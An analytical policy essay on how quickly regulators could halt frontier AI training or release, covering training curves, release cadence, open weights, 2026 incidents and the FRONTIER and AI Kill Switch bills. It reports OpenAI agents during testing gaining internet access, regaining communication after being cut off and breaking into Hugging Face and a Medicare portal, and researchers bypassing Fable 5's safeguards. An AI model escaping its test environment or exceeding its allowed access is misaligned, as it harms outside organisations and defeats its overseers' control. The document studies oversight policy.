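A model becomes capable before its training run ends. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports tests of an eight-billion-parameter model at regular points in its 21-day run. The model's error in predicting new text fell quickly in the first half of the run and then levelled off. If a larger model followed the same pattern, it would already have most of its general ability on day 45 of a 90-day run, when the agency in the example proposes its order.

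A large model can also overtake a finished smaller one early in its training run. *SHARE* (2026) describes two models for research in the humanities and social sciences, with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters. The finished smaller model had a perplexity of 11.94, where a lower score means better text prediction. The larger model scored 5.26 after 15% of its planned training, which its developers took as a sign that it was already much more capable.

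These are small models, and a model can predict text well without being able to help with a weapon. Dangerous skills may depend more on the later stages of training, as DeepSeek's jump from V3 to R1 suggests. Even in those stages, much of the gain can come early. Microsoft AI found that performance in reinforcement learning rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. On such a curve, the first thousand steps after step 100 improve performance slightly more than the next nine thousand.

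Developers are also teaching models practical skills earlier in training. The K2 Team added examples of a model using tools and completing long tasks well before post-training, starting when it began to extend the length of text the model could handle. A halt order on day 80 could prevent release and further improvement, but the saved weights might already hold most of the ability that worried the agency. The order would then have to cover use, copying and security of the weights as well as further training.

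### From the end of training to the first users

Few companies publish both the day a model finished training and the day it reached users. For GPT-4, OpenAI has given the month training finished, August 2022, and the release date, March 14, 2023. OpenAI spent the seven months in between on testing and further training. In the example, a gap that long would put the release at about day 300 and give the agency more than eight months between its discovery and the release.

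OpenAI disclosed at GPT-4's launch that its staff had been using the model during those months for programming, sales, customer support and content moderation. Microsoft revealed the same day that Bing had been running an early version for the previous five weeks. Employees, and then some members of the public, were therefore using GPT-4 before its official release. An order against "release" would need to define that word carefully, or a developer could give a model to a partner's customers before the official launch.

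Later intervals appear to be shorter, though the evidence is indirect. When Epoch AI compares a company's research spending with the models it produced, it assumes a model comes out about one quarter after the spending. OpenAI announced test results for its o3 model on December 20, 2024, and released it 117 days later, on April 16, 2025. A working version therefore existed by December, but OpenAI may have continued training it after the announcement.

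Companies often open access in steps. Users had o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model, for about three months before the full o1 became available to software developers. xAI announced Grok 3 on February 17, 2025, but Epoch AI gives April 9 as the release date of the version it scored, probably because outside developers got access then. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* that a Google model took first place on its index on October 28, while only selected users could try it.

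Staged access can help an agency because outside experts may find a danger while only a few thousand people have the model. But it also means misuse could begin earlier, perhaps weeks before the general release, which leaves the agency less time.

A long interval also doesn't guarantee a thorough search for dangers. Microsoft AI had staff and outside testers attack MAI-Thinking-1 throughout its development, and used what they found to train it further. Successful attacks fell by about 22% in the top-priority problem areas. But structured tests of dangerous capabilities, and of how much the model would help someone cause harm, were outside the scope of that release. An agency that relied on the developer to detect a biological risk like the one in the example might not learn of the risk until after launch. Testing is also risky, since models broke into outside companies' systems during tests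 in 2026.

### How fast new models arrive and spread

The leading companies now release models too often for each one to need its own 90-day training run followed by months of testing. The dates in Epoch AI's index show this pace up to the summer of 2026.

| Company | Successive releases | Days between them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 (December 11, 2025), GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol (July 9, 2026) | 56, 28, 49, 77 |
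| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 24, 2025), 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, Claude Opus 5 (July 24, 2026) | 73, 70, 42, 57 |

The average gap between releases was about 53 days at OpenAI and 61 at Anthropic. The companies either train several models at once or keep improving the same base, and probably do both. In July 2026, eight companies released twelve of the models in Epoch's index. Google DeepMind's pace then rose further. Artificial Analysis (2026), in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, counted the model released on November 18 as the company's fourth in seven weeks.

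A halt order that named one version could be out of date within two months. The developer might replace it with a slightly different model before a ruling, then argue that the evidence no longer applied. To prevent this, the order would have to cover later models from the same base, or any model with the same dangerous ability. That would make it harder to write and more open to challenge as too broad.

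The number of very large models is also growing. Grok 3 was the first model known to have been trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If current trends continue, Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, an average of one new model every six or seven days between those dates. Most would never need a halt order, but an agency with a few expert staff could not examine each one closely.

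A new AI product can gain users quickly. ChatGPT had a million users within five days of its launch in November 2022. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on October 21 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for the company's Muse agent in its first month and a half (CNA, 2026, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*). That is an average of more than 200,000 new accounts a day.

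A new model inside an existing product can spread much faster, because the product's users have already signed up. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, about 700 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and the company began giving free and paying users the new model that day. Not all of them would have used it that week, and very few would have wanted to do harm. But if one user in ten million were looking for help with a biological weapon, 700 million users would include 70 such people. For such a danger, even a few days' delay after release could matter.

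### Why nobody can recall published weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer cut off the people who use them. The final weights of K2's largest model take up 758 gigabytes, so they can be downloaded in under two hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Each copy works as well as the original, without further contact with the developer.

Independence from the developer is one of the main reasons organisations want open models. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) explains that many businesses need models they can inspect, host and adapt entirely within systems they own. A hospital, for example, can then keep patient records in the building. But when organisations run a model on their own systems, neither the developer nor a government can see who is running it or switch it off. An agency could order a hosting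 site to remove the model's files, but the order would not reach copies on private computers or on servers abroad.

The K2 Team published its models under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the work. The owner cannot withdraw the licence from people who follow its terms. A new law could override those rights within one country, but officials would still have to find the copies. Further training alters a model's weights, so a search for files identical to the original would miss copies changed in this way. It can also remove the model's safety training.

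Open releases often include more than the finished model. K2's developers also published 68 saved versions of the largest model from different stages of its training, along with compressed versions, the training code and much of the data. If an agency somehow removed every copy of the final weights, a user could start from one of the last saved versions and repeat the rest of the training.

An order halting one company's hosted model may also delay access to its abilities by only months, unless it covers the open models that follow. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 152.0 on Epoch's index when it came out on June 16, 2026. The first model of any kind to pass that score was Gemini 3 Pro, released on November 18, 2025. Open-weight models therefore took seven months to reach a level that was first available only through a company's servers. The gap may be wider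 for particular skills, and it would probably grow if open developers lost access to chips or to other companies' outputs.

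## Government interventions and AI incidents of 2026, day by day

In June 2026 the US government cut off public access to a frontier model without a hearing, about a day after learning of a possible flaw in it. That summer, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of two other organisations, and in one case the government concerned found out only months later. An agency can evidently issue a halt order quickly, but it may learn far too late that it needs one. These cases involve only two companies, and nobody tried to stop a training run, so they are better evidence about speed than about what courts would allow.

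### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was released to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems. Most of the hours in the table come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

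| Date and Eastern Time | Event | Days since release |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models | 0 |
| June 11, night | Amazon tells officials that its researchers have got past the safeguards | 2 |
| June 12, 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models | 3 |
| June 12, 5:21 pm | The Commerce Department's letter arrives | 3 |
| June 12, about 10 pm | Users lose access | 3 |
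| June 26 | Commerce lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 | 17 |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls on both models | 21 |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide | 22 |

The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. It did not restrict American users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The June 26 exemption helped over 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), but it did not help users of Fable 5.

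The government learned of the danger about two days after the release (*D*). Its order took effect less than a day later (*H*), and Anthropic complied in under five hours (*C*). Anthropic could act that fast because it had not published the weights, and the model ran on servers that it or its cloud partners controlled.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The model had been out for only three days, so that figure probably counts everyone who could use it, not just those who had.

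The government could have objected earlier. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified officials of the planned release several times and they did not object. Anthropic also says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before launch. A longer standstill would have given these testers more time, but they might still have missed Amazon's method or considered it too minor to report.

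### Why the law required no hearing

The letter cited two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, authorises interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

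The department had often sent similar private letters to companies that export chips and chipmaking equipment to China. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter unprecedented in breadth because it covered every foreign national in the world.

Export-control law exempts such letters from the formal hearing rules. Under section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, sections 553 to 559 of title 5 do not apply to the department's work under the export-control statute. Those sections contain the rules for formal adjudication and the right to a warning before losing a licence. Sections 701 to 706, which companies normally use to challenge an agency in court, do not apply either. The exemption's two exceptions concern penalties for violations, so the department must offer a hearing before it fines an exporter but not before it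 tells one to get a licence.

The exemption does not override the Constitution, so Anthropic could still have argued that due process entitled it to an explanation of the evidence and a chance to reply. The exemption also covers only what the department does under the export-control statute, and this order may have gone beyond it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user abroad sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights or code. Mayer Brown adds that the department had issued three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, treating remote use of software as outside export controls.

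The department could respond that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training on huge numbers of its answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay rejects this argument because the rules do not treat potential access to a technology as an export. A bill before Congress would explicitly let the department regulate remote access, which also suggests that the department lacked clear authority in June. Under the existing rules, the critics seem to have the stronger case.

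Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, 11 days after the order. It asked a federal court to cancel the directive and planned to seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026). The government lifted the controls a week later. Even a strong legal argument is of limited use to a company if its product is unavailable until the court rules.

An export letter would also be a poor way to stop the 90-day training run in the example. It could keep foreign engineers away from the model, which might badly slow a developer that employs many of them. But it would not stop American engineers from continuing the training or using the finished model inside the company.

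### Whether the order was a mistake

Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the danger. By that evening, the government had given the company only verbal evidence, about one narrow way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had also seen a report that it believed was the basis for the order.

Anthropic later tested the main claims in Amazon's report. Several less capable models found the same software flaws as Fable. Fable had also shown how to exploit one flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same. If those results are right, withdrawing Fable barely hindered attackers, who could have used another model.

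Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and received the report from Anthropic, told Axios that the government's response was far out of proportion to the findings. In her view, the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending their own software need AI to answer.

Officials instead feared that hostile actors could remove Fable's safeguards and reach the much stronger hacking abilities underneath. An administration official said that no other model had reached the level of Mythos, so comparisons with weaker models would not have resolved this concern. A bypass that reveals little can still indicate that more serious ones exist. A person familiar with the government's thinking also blamed Anthropic for dismissing the report as isolated when it could have fixed the problem or paused access.

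Anthropic fixed it while the models were offline. Its new filter blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong.

The order was probably an overreaction to this particular report. But most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a lot of money at stake, and that evidence covers only one technique, not the whole risk. Officials may also have had intelligence they did not share.

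A short hearing could have tested the most important claim, that other models had the same ability, because engineers can run that comparison quickly. Anthropic's executives made this claim to officials by telephone on June 12, after learning that the controls were coming, but no independent person was there to assess it. Even one day with the written report and an outside expert might have exposed a mistake, though the model would have stayed available for that day.

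The two sides ended the dispute by agreement. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke those commitments or circumstances changed. Nobody ruled on the original evidence, so the agreement does not show who was right.

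Few of the critics rejected government intervention altogether. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set by statute. Some European lawmakers were more worried about relying on American companies at all, and described Washington's power as a "kill switch".

### The 30-day review and the delay to GPT-5.6

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary process for developers to offer the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners.

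A leaked draft had allowed 90 days. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Trump was due to sign a version on May 21, but the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, had called the president that morning and reportedly passed on the industry's concern that voluntary reviews would become compulsory licensing and slow American companies down.

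A 90-day review would have been long by the industry's standards. OpenAI's recent releases had come about 53 days apart, so it could easily have had two models under review at once. Frazier and Rozenshtein also questioned whether CAISI had the staff to keep up, though they thought the security benefits were worth the delay. The 30-day limit shortens the delay for developers, but the aldrin case took twice that long, and a serious dispute about test results could easily outlast the limit.

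OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was the first prominent model to go through government review after the Anthropic order. On June 26 the company released it to a small group of partners and shared their names with the government. Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch but changed it at the government's request. Twelve days later, on July 8, the administration cleared a broad release, and OpenAI launched the model the next day.

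OpenAI agreed to this standstill, so no hearing was needed, though how freely it agreed is debatable. The executive order said it created no compulsory licensing or approval. But the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic and could hardly refuse. An administration official had also told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the administration first.

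The comparison with licensing fairly describes the pressure on developers, but a real licensing system would normally give them published standards and a decision they could appeal. The administration reportedly finished its review framework in early August but did not publish it. Although the voluntary process delayed GPT-5.6 for less time than any of the formal hearings with known dates took, a developer that disagreed would have had trouble showing that officials had broken their own rules.

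### How fast judges acted on the supply-chain dispute

Anthropic was already fighting the government in court over a different order. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but the company refused to allow their use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk unless it gave in by 5 pm on February 27. President Trump announced a government-wide ban at 3:47 pm that day, before the deadline.

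CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth relied on two statutes. A federal trial court in California heard the challenge under one statute, and the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, had exclusive jurisdiction over challenges under the other.

| Date | Event | Days since the ban |
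|---|---|---|
| February 27 | Trump and Hegseth announce the restrictions | 0 |
| March 3 | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk | 4 |
| March 9 | Anthropic sues in California | 10 |
| March 26 | The California court suspends the restrictions | 27 |
| May 19 | The D.C. Circuit hears arguments | 81 |
| July 30 | The California court hears final arguments | 153 |
| August 27 | The California court rules for Anthropic | 181 |
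| September 25 | The D.C. Circuit rules for the Pentagon | 210 |

The California court issued a preliminary injunction 17 days after the complaint. At that pace, an injunction against the halt order in the example could have let Anthropic's counterpart resume training on day 62. A final ruling took another five months, which would be far too slow to settle whether a particular training run should continue.

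In her final ruling, Judge Rita Lin also considered whether a hearing should have come first. She applied the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The Pentagon's only analysis was a four-page memorandum written after the public announcements. In it, the Pentagon warned that Anthropic might disable or alter its models during military operations, but undisputed evidence showed that the company had no access to a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

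Lin found that Anthropic could easily have cleared up this misunderstanding if officials had told it their concerns. The government had shown no urgency that justified acting before it heard from the company. Lin held that without such urgency, the government had to give Anthropic notice, disclose the unclassified evidence and let it reply at least in writing. That standard resembles the short prior hearing in *Loudermill*, so it would not force an agency to hold a long hearing before every halt.

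The D.C. Circuit was much more sympathetic to the Pentagon. It agreed to hear the case quickly but refused to suspend the designation in the meantime, weighing financial harm to one company against the risk of interfering in military procurement during a war (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). In September it upheld the designation 2–1 and rejected the due process claim (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The California ruling remained in force for the other statute.

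The two courts had six months and extensive evidence, and still reached opposite conclusions about essentially the same decision. An agency official with a few hours and a disputed test result will often have a harder job. The D.C. Circuit also held that the Pentagon did not have to show bad intent, because the statute concerned only what Anthropic did. A court that read an AI safety law the same way could uphold a halt order against a developer that had acted in good faith.

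Neither case is a close precedent for halting a training run, because the restrictions limited Anthropic's dealings with the government and its contractors, and the company kept training models and selling them to everyone else. A judge might be more cautious about suspending an order that keeps a possibly dangerous model from finishing training. Congress could also affect the outcome by choosing which court hears these cases, since the same company got quick relief in one court but not in the other.

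### How late the break-ins came to light

The next table compares the response to Fable 5 with the two OpenAI incidents. Day counts start from the release or break-in, where the known dates allow.

| Case | Starting point | Detection | Disclosure | Official action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Release on June 9 | June 11, when officials received Amazon's report (2 days) | June 12 (3 days) | Order on June 12 (3 days) |
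| Hugging Face | Break-in in July | By July 16 (15 days at most) | Hugging Face on July 16, OpenAI on July 21 (20 days at most) | Apparently no halt order |
| Australian Medicare | Breach in June | By September | To the government in September (63 to 121 days) | Plans for a crackdown by November |

The authorities took longest to learn of the Medicare breach. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that in June an OpenAI agent had got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not find out until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

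Even if the delay was only 63 days, OpenAI might have replaced the model involved before the government could have asked for a halt. A faster hearing would have made no difference while the government did not know anything had happened.

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, was the first to find the attack on its systems. It disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing which company's AI was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether OpenAI had been affected. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI found unusual activity on its own systems on July 19 and realised the next day that its models had caused both that activity and the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI made this public on July 21 (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, 2026).

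Willison's timeline, which he based on a talk by OpenAI staff, begins much earlier, with a training run on May 7. The next day, an agent tried to break into one of OpenAI's internal systems. Agents first gained indirect access to the internet on May 26, and their activity caused an internal outage on July 4. OpenAI then removed their access, but on July 8 they found another way to communicate.

The discovery on July 20 came 73 days after the first attempt on May 8, a gap that would cover most of a 90-day run. More than one model was involved, and OpenAI began training another on June 11, so there was no single run for an agency to halt. OpenAI saw part of the problem by July 4. If a law had required it to report the outage immediately, an agency would have had at most 12 days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. That would have been enough time for an emergency order, but not for a hearing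 like those in the pesticide cases.

The government's review of GPT-5.6 could not have prevented the attack, because the 12-day delay controlled which outsiders could use the model, not how OpenAI tested its models. OpenAI says in its technical report that an internal-only research model was responsible for much of the activity during testing, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. A halt order could have stopped the attack only if it had covered internal testing and taken effect before the attack on Hugging Face's systems in July, when outsiders had no reason to suspect OpenAI.

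## Timetables in AI laws and bills

No U.S. federal law sets a timetable for halting a frontier model, but several proposals in Congress would give the government power to order a halt. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an order that takes effect immediately, and a developer that asked for a hearing would get a decision within 40 days of the order. In the European Union, the Commission can already make a company restrict or withdraw a model, normally after giving the company at least ten working days to reply.

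### The FRONTIER Act as a calendar

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on July 23 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). They had released a much longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, seven weeks earlier.

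Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be that the model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Covered incidents include helping someone make a biological weapon. "Imminent" means only that the risk is "present or impending", so the harm itself may be some way off. In the 90-day example, the Secretary could plausibly find such a risk on day 45, weeks before the model is finished.

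The Secretary starts with a provisional order. Before issuing it, the Secretary must notify the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem and to be heard, unless the danger is too imminent to allow this. In that case the Secretary must explain why in writing.

The bill sets no length for this first hearing. An official could allow an afternoon or a month, and the developer could keep training throughout, because nothing stops it until the Secretary serves an order. It is also unclear whether a warning as short as the 90 minutes Anthropic got in June would count. A fixed period of a day or two would guard against both token and long hearings.

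Once the Secretary serves the provisional order, the developer has 10 days to ask for an expedited hearing. The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of receiving the request. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or 7 days after the decision if that comes sooner. To continue the halt, the Secretary must issue a final order before then. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time by making a new finding on the current facts.

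| Step | Developer asks on day 10 | Developer asks on day 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary serves the provisional order | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Developer asks for a hearing | Day 10 | Day 1 |
| Latest date for the decision | Day 40 | Day 31 |
| Provisional order lapses, if the decision comes that late | Day 45 | Day 38 |
| Time left to issue a final order | 5 days | 7 days |
| Final order lapses, if issued at the last moment | Day 135 | Day 128 |

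Five days should be enough if officials draft the final order during the hearing. If the developer never asks for a hearing, the Secretary can issue a final order any time from the end of the 10-day period until day 45.

A late decision would be a much bigger problem, because the Secretary can issue a final order only after the hearing is decided and while the provisional order is still in effect. If the decision came after day 45, the halt would end with nothing to replace it, and the Secretary could not issue a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts had materially changed. A government shutdown like the 43-day one in 2025 could use up almost the whole period. The bill also has no provision for extensions, so giving a developer more time to prepare would run into the same deadline.

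Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The government could not send an export-control letter instead of holding a hearing, as it did in June. But officials who missed the deadline would have no other tool, and would have to find new evidence, such as a worse test result from a later version of the model.

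If the Secretary served the order on day 45 of the example run, the decision could come as late as day 85. A developer that won could resume that day and finish on day 130, 40 days late. At the recent pace of releases, a mistaken order could delay a developer by most of a release cycle. If the Secretary won and issued the final order as late as allowed, the run could not resume until day 180.

The developer's one quicker option is to ask the Secretary to rescind the order, which it can do at any time. The Secretary must answer within 14 days, and must rescind the order if the developer has met the order's conditions or if the activity would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. This would suit a developer that can fix the problem, for example by improving its security against theft. A developer that says the test was wrong would probably do better at the hearing, where it is entitled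 to see the evidence.

### The burden of proof and the limits on court review

The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to show at the expedited hearing that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define the phrase, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule uses it to distinguish a sound emergency order from one based on suspicion or error, so the standard probably requires much less than proof that a disaster would happen.

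The Secretary must also give the developer all the information behind the order. That would have helped Anthropic in June, when it had to respond to a claim that officials had described only verbally. But the bill makes no exception here for classified material, though it allows a classified annex in reports to Congress. If the warning came from an intelligence agency, the Secretary might have to choose between showing it to the developer and defending the order without it.

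Only people within the department that issued the order take part in the decision, unlike in emergency aviation cases. The Secretary may appoint a hearing officer, who need not be an administrative law judge.

No court could review the evidence for a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. Before that, a developer could sue only on constitutional grounds, for example by arguing that section 8 denies due process. If the provisional order lapsed without a final one, no court would ever decide whether the evidence had justified it. A developer could therefore lose up to 45 days without a judge examining the facts.

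After a final order, the developer can sue only in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within 10 days. The order stays in force unless the court suspends it, which requires finding it arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Either side then has 30 days to appeal to the D.C. Circuit. A single court would avoid conflicting rulings like those in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

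The timetable would probably satisfy due process in most cases. The Supreme Court accepted up to 90 days between a request and a decision in *Mallen*, whereas the FRONTIER Act allows 30. The timetable also avoids the fault the Court found in *Barchi*, because a decision made on time would come before the provisional order expires. But the bill does not require an independent check, such as the indictment in *Mallen*, before a provisional order. It is weakest on speech, because a halt that no judge could review for 45 days would be hard to reconcile with *Freedman* if a court treated the release of a model as protected expression.

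### Whether the FRONTIER Act covers an unfinished model

The bill expressly lets the Secretary suspend "development", which ought to include training, but its definitions are less clear. It defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations and is "made available or used" in commerce. A developer could argue on day 45 that its half-trained model meets neither condition.

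The computing threshold matters more for some runs than for others. At a steady pace, a run the size of Grok 3's, at 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations over 90 days, would pass 10²⁶ on about day 26. A run planned for 1.5 × 10²⁶ over the same period would not pass it until day 60, so on day 45 the Secretary might have no frontier model to halt. If the developer is training an existing model further, the earlier computation counts too, so many of these runs would be past the threshold from the start.

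A court would probably try to give the word "development" some effect, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office plainly describes a power to suspend development. But arguing over the word could take up some of the 30 days. Congress could prevent the dispute by adding "or is being trained" to the definition.

Once in force, an order covers any version made by further training of the same weights and any later model trained in substantial part on the halted model's outputs, so a developer could not escape it by releasing a slightly different version. Anyone who broke the order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

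The bill does less to ensure that the Secretary learns of a danger in time. Its main source of warnings is independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government licenses to examine the largest developers. According to the Trahan summary, an organisation that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years have to hire one. The Secretary could halt a smaller company's run but might have no early warning about it.

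Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill and notes that these organisations would report every six months. A 90-day run could start and finish between two reports, so oversight of it would depend mostly on the 72-hour duty. King would also require an assessment of any developer that meets either the revenue or the spending test, since a company could spend far more than $10 billion before selling anything.

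King also objects that officials could raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so a dangerous model might eventually fall below the threshold. King suggests letting officials move it in either direction, or covering any model that scores high enough on chosen benchmarks. Evaluators could also apply the benchmark test during a training run, using a saved version of the model, without waiting for total computation to reach 10²⁶.

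Most published praise for the bill concerns its audits and its narrower limits on state law, with little about its deadlines. King quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who had considered the earlier draft harmful, as calling FRONTIER "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Nat Purser of AVERI, in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date but wanted further changes to the text. Neither remark is evidence that the 45-day limit is long enough, or short enough to be fair.

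### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a much simpler bill on the same day. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would make large AI companies keep the technical ability to shut their systems down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
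|---|---|---|
| What must have happened | The model presents an imminent catastrophic risk | An incident has already occurred |
| Hearing before the order | Yes, unless the danger is too close | None required |
| Time to object | 10 days | 48 hours |
| Time to answer the objection | 30 days | 5 days, with silence counting as refusal |
| Length of the order | 45 days, then up to 90 at a time | No fixed end |
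| Court review of the evidence | Only after a final order | Available at once, on a petition filed within 60 days |

A company that petitioned at the last minute would know the result within seven days of the order. The process is much faster than the FRONTIER Act's, but it gives the company much weaker protections. The Secretary does not have to hold a hearing, disclose the evidence or prove anything, and can refuse the petition by doing nothing. The petition does not suspend the order. The company is entitled to a hearing before the Secretary fines it for disobeying the order, but not before or after the shutdown.

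A court might well decide that five days of silence is not an adequate hearing. The bill partly compensates by letting the company go straight to the D.C. Circuit, which could presumably suspend the order while it considered the case. But in 2026 that court refused to suspend the Pentagon's restrictions on Anthropic. Because the bill sets no deadline for the court's ruling and no expiry date for the order, a mistaken shutdown could last longer than one under the FRONTIER Act.

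The bill almost certainly would not help in the example, because nothing has gone wrong by day 45. The bill covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing, namely interference with a shutdown, concealment from monitoring, loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. Test results suggesting that a model could help make a weapon are not an incident.

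The definitions also suggest that the bill does not cover training. A company is covered only if it offers the technology to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A new model in training has no customers or revenue. The government could argue that "technology" means a whole product line, such as ChatGPT, rather than one model. The Secretary must also update the definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment, and might extend them. As written, though, the bill is for systems already in use, and the actions it lists are stopping a model's responses, cutting off users and shutting the system down.

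*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presented the bill as a response to the recent attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models and the Commerce Department's recent "awkward" use of export law against Anthropic. The bill's text doesn't fit either event very well. A way around Fable 5's safeguards would not count as an incident on its own. OpenAI could claim the exemption because its models attacked Hugging Face during testing. The government would then have to argue that the test was no longer controlled once the models got out. The poor fit may be because the posted text has a drafting date of July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

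Supporters sometimes describe a broader power than the bill contains. Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation said in the same announcement that the government could act when a deployed system posed "a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill uses "credible risk" only for the safeguards that companies might have to maintain. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI welcomed the bill but said more work was needed on the risk of human extinction from superintelligent AI. Waiting until an incident has occurred would be a serious weakness in dealing with a danger of that kind.

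Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. A shutdown order could follow within hours of the report, but the wait for the report might matter more than the speed of the petition.

### Waiting periods and licences

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a standstill in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), under which a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The plan also includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training runs. He opposes a general pause.

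If the wait began when the example run finished on day 90, the model could not help build its successor until day 150, or day 180 with the longer wait. The agency that found the danger on day 45 would have 105 to 135 days before that use could begin. A provisional order and an expedited hearing under the FRONTIER Act would fit in that time with more than two months to spare.

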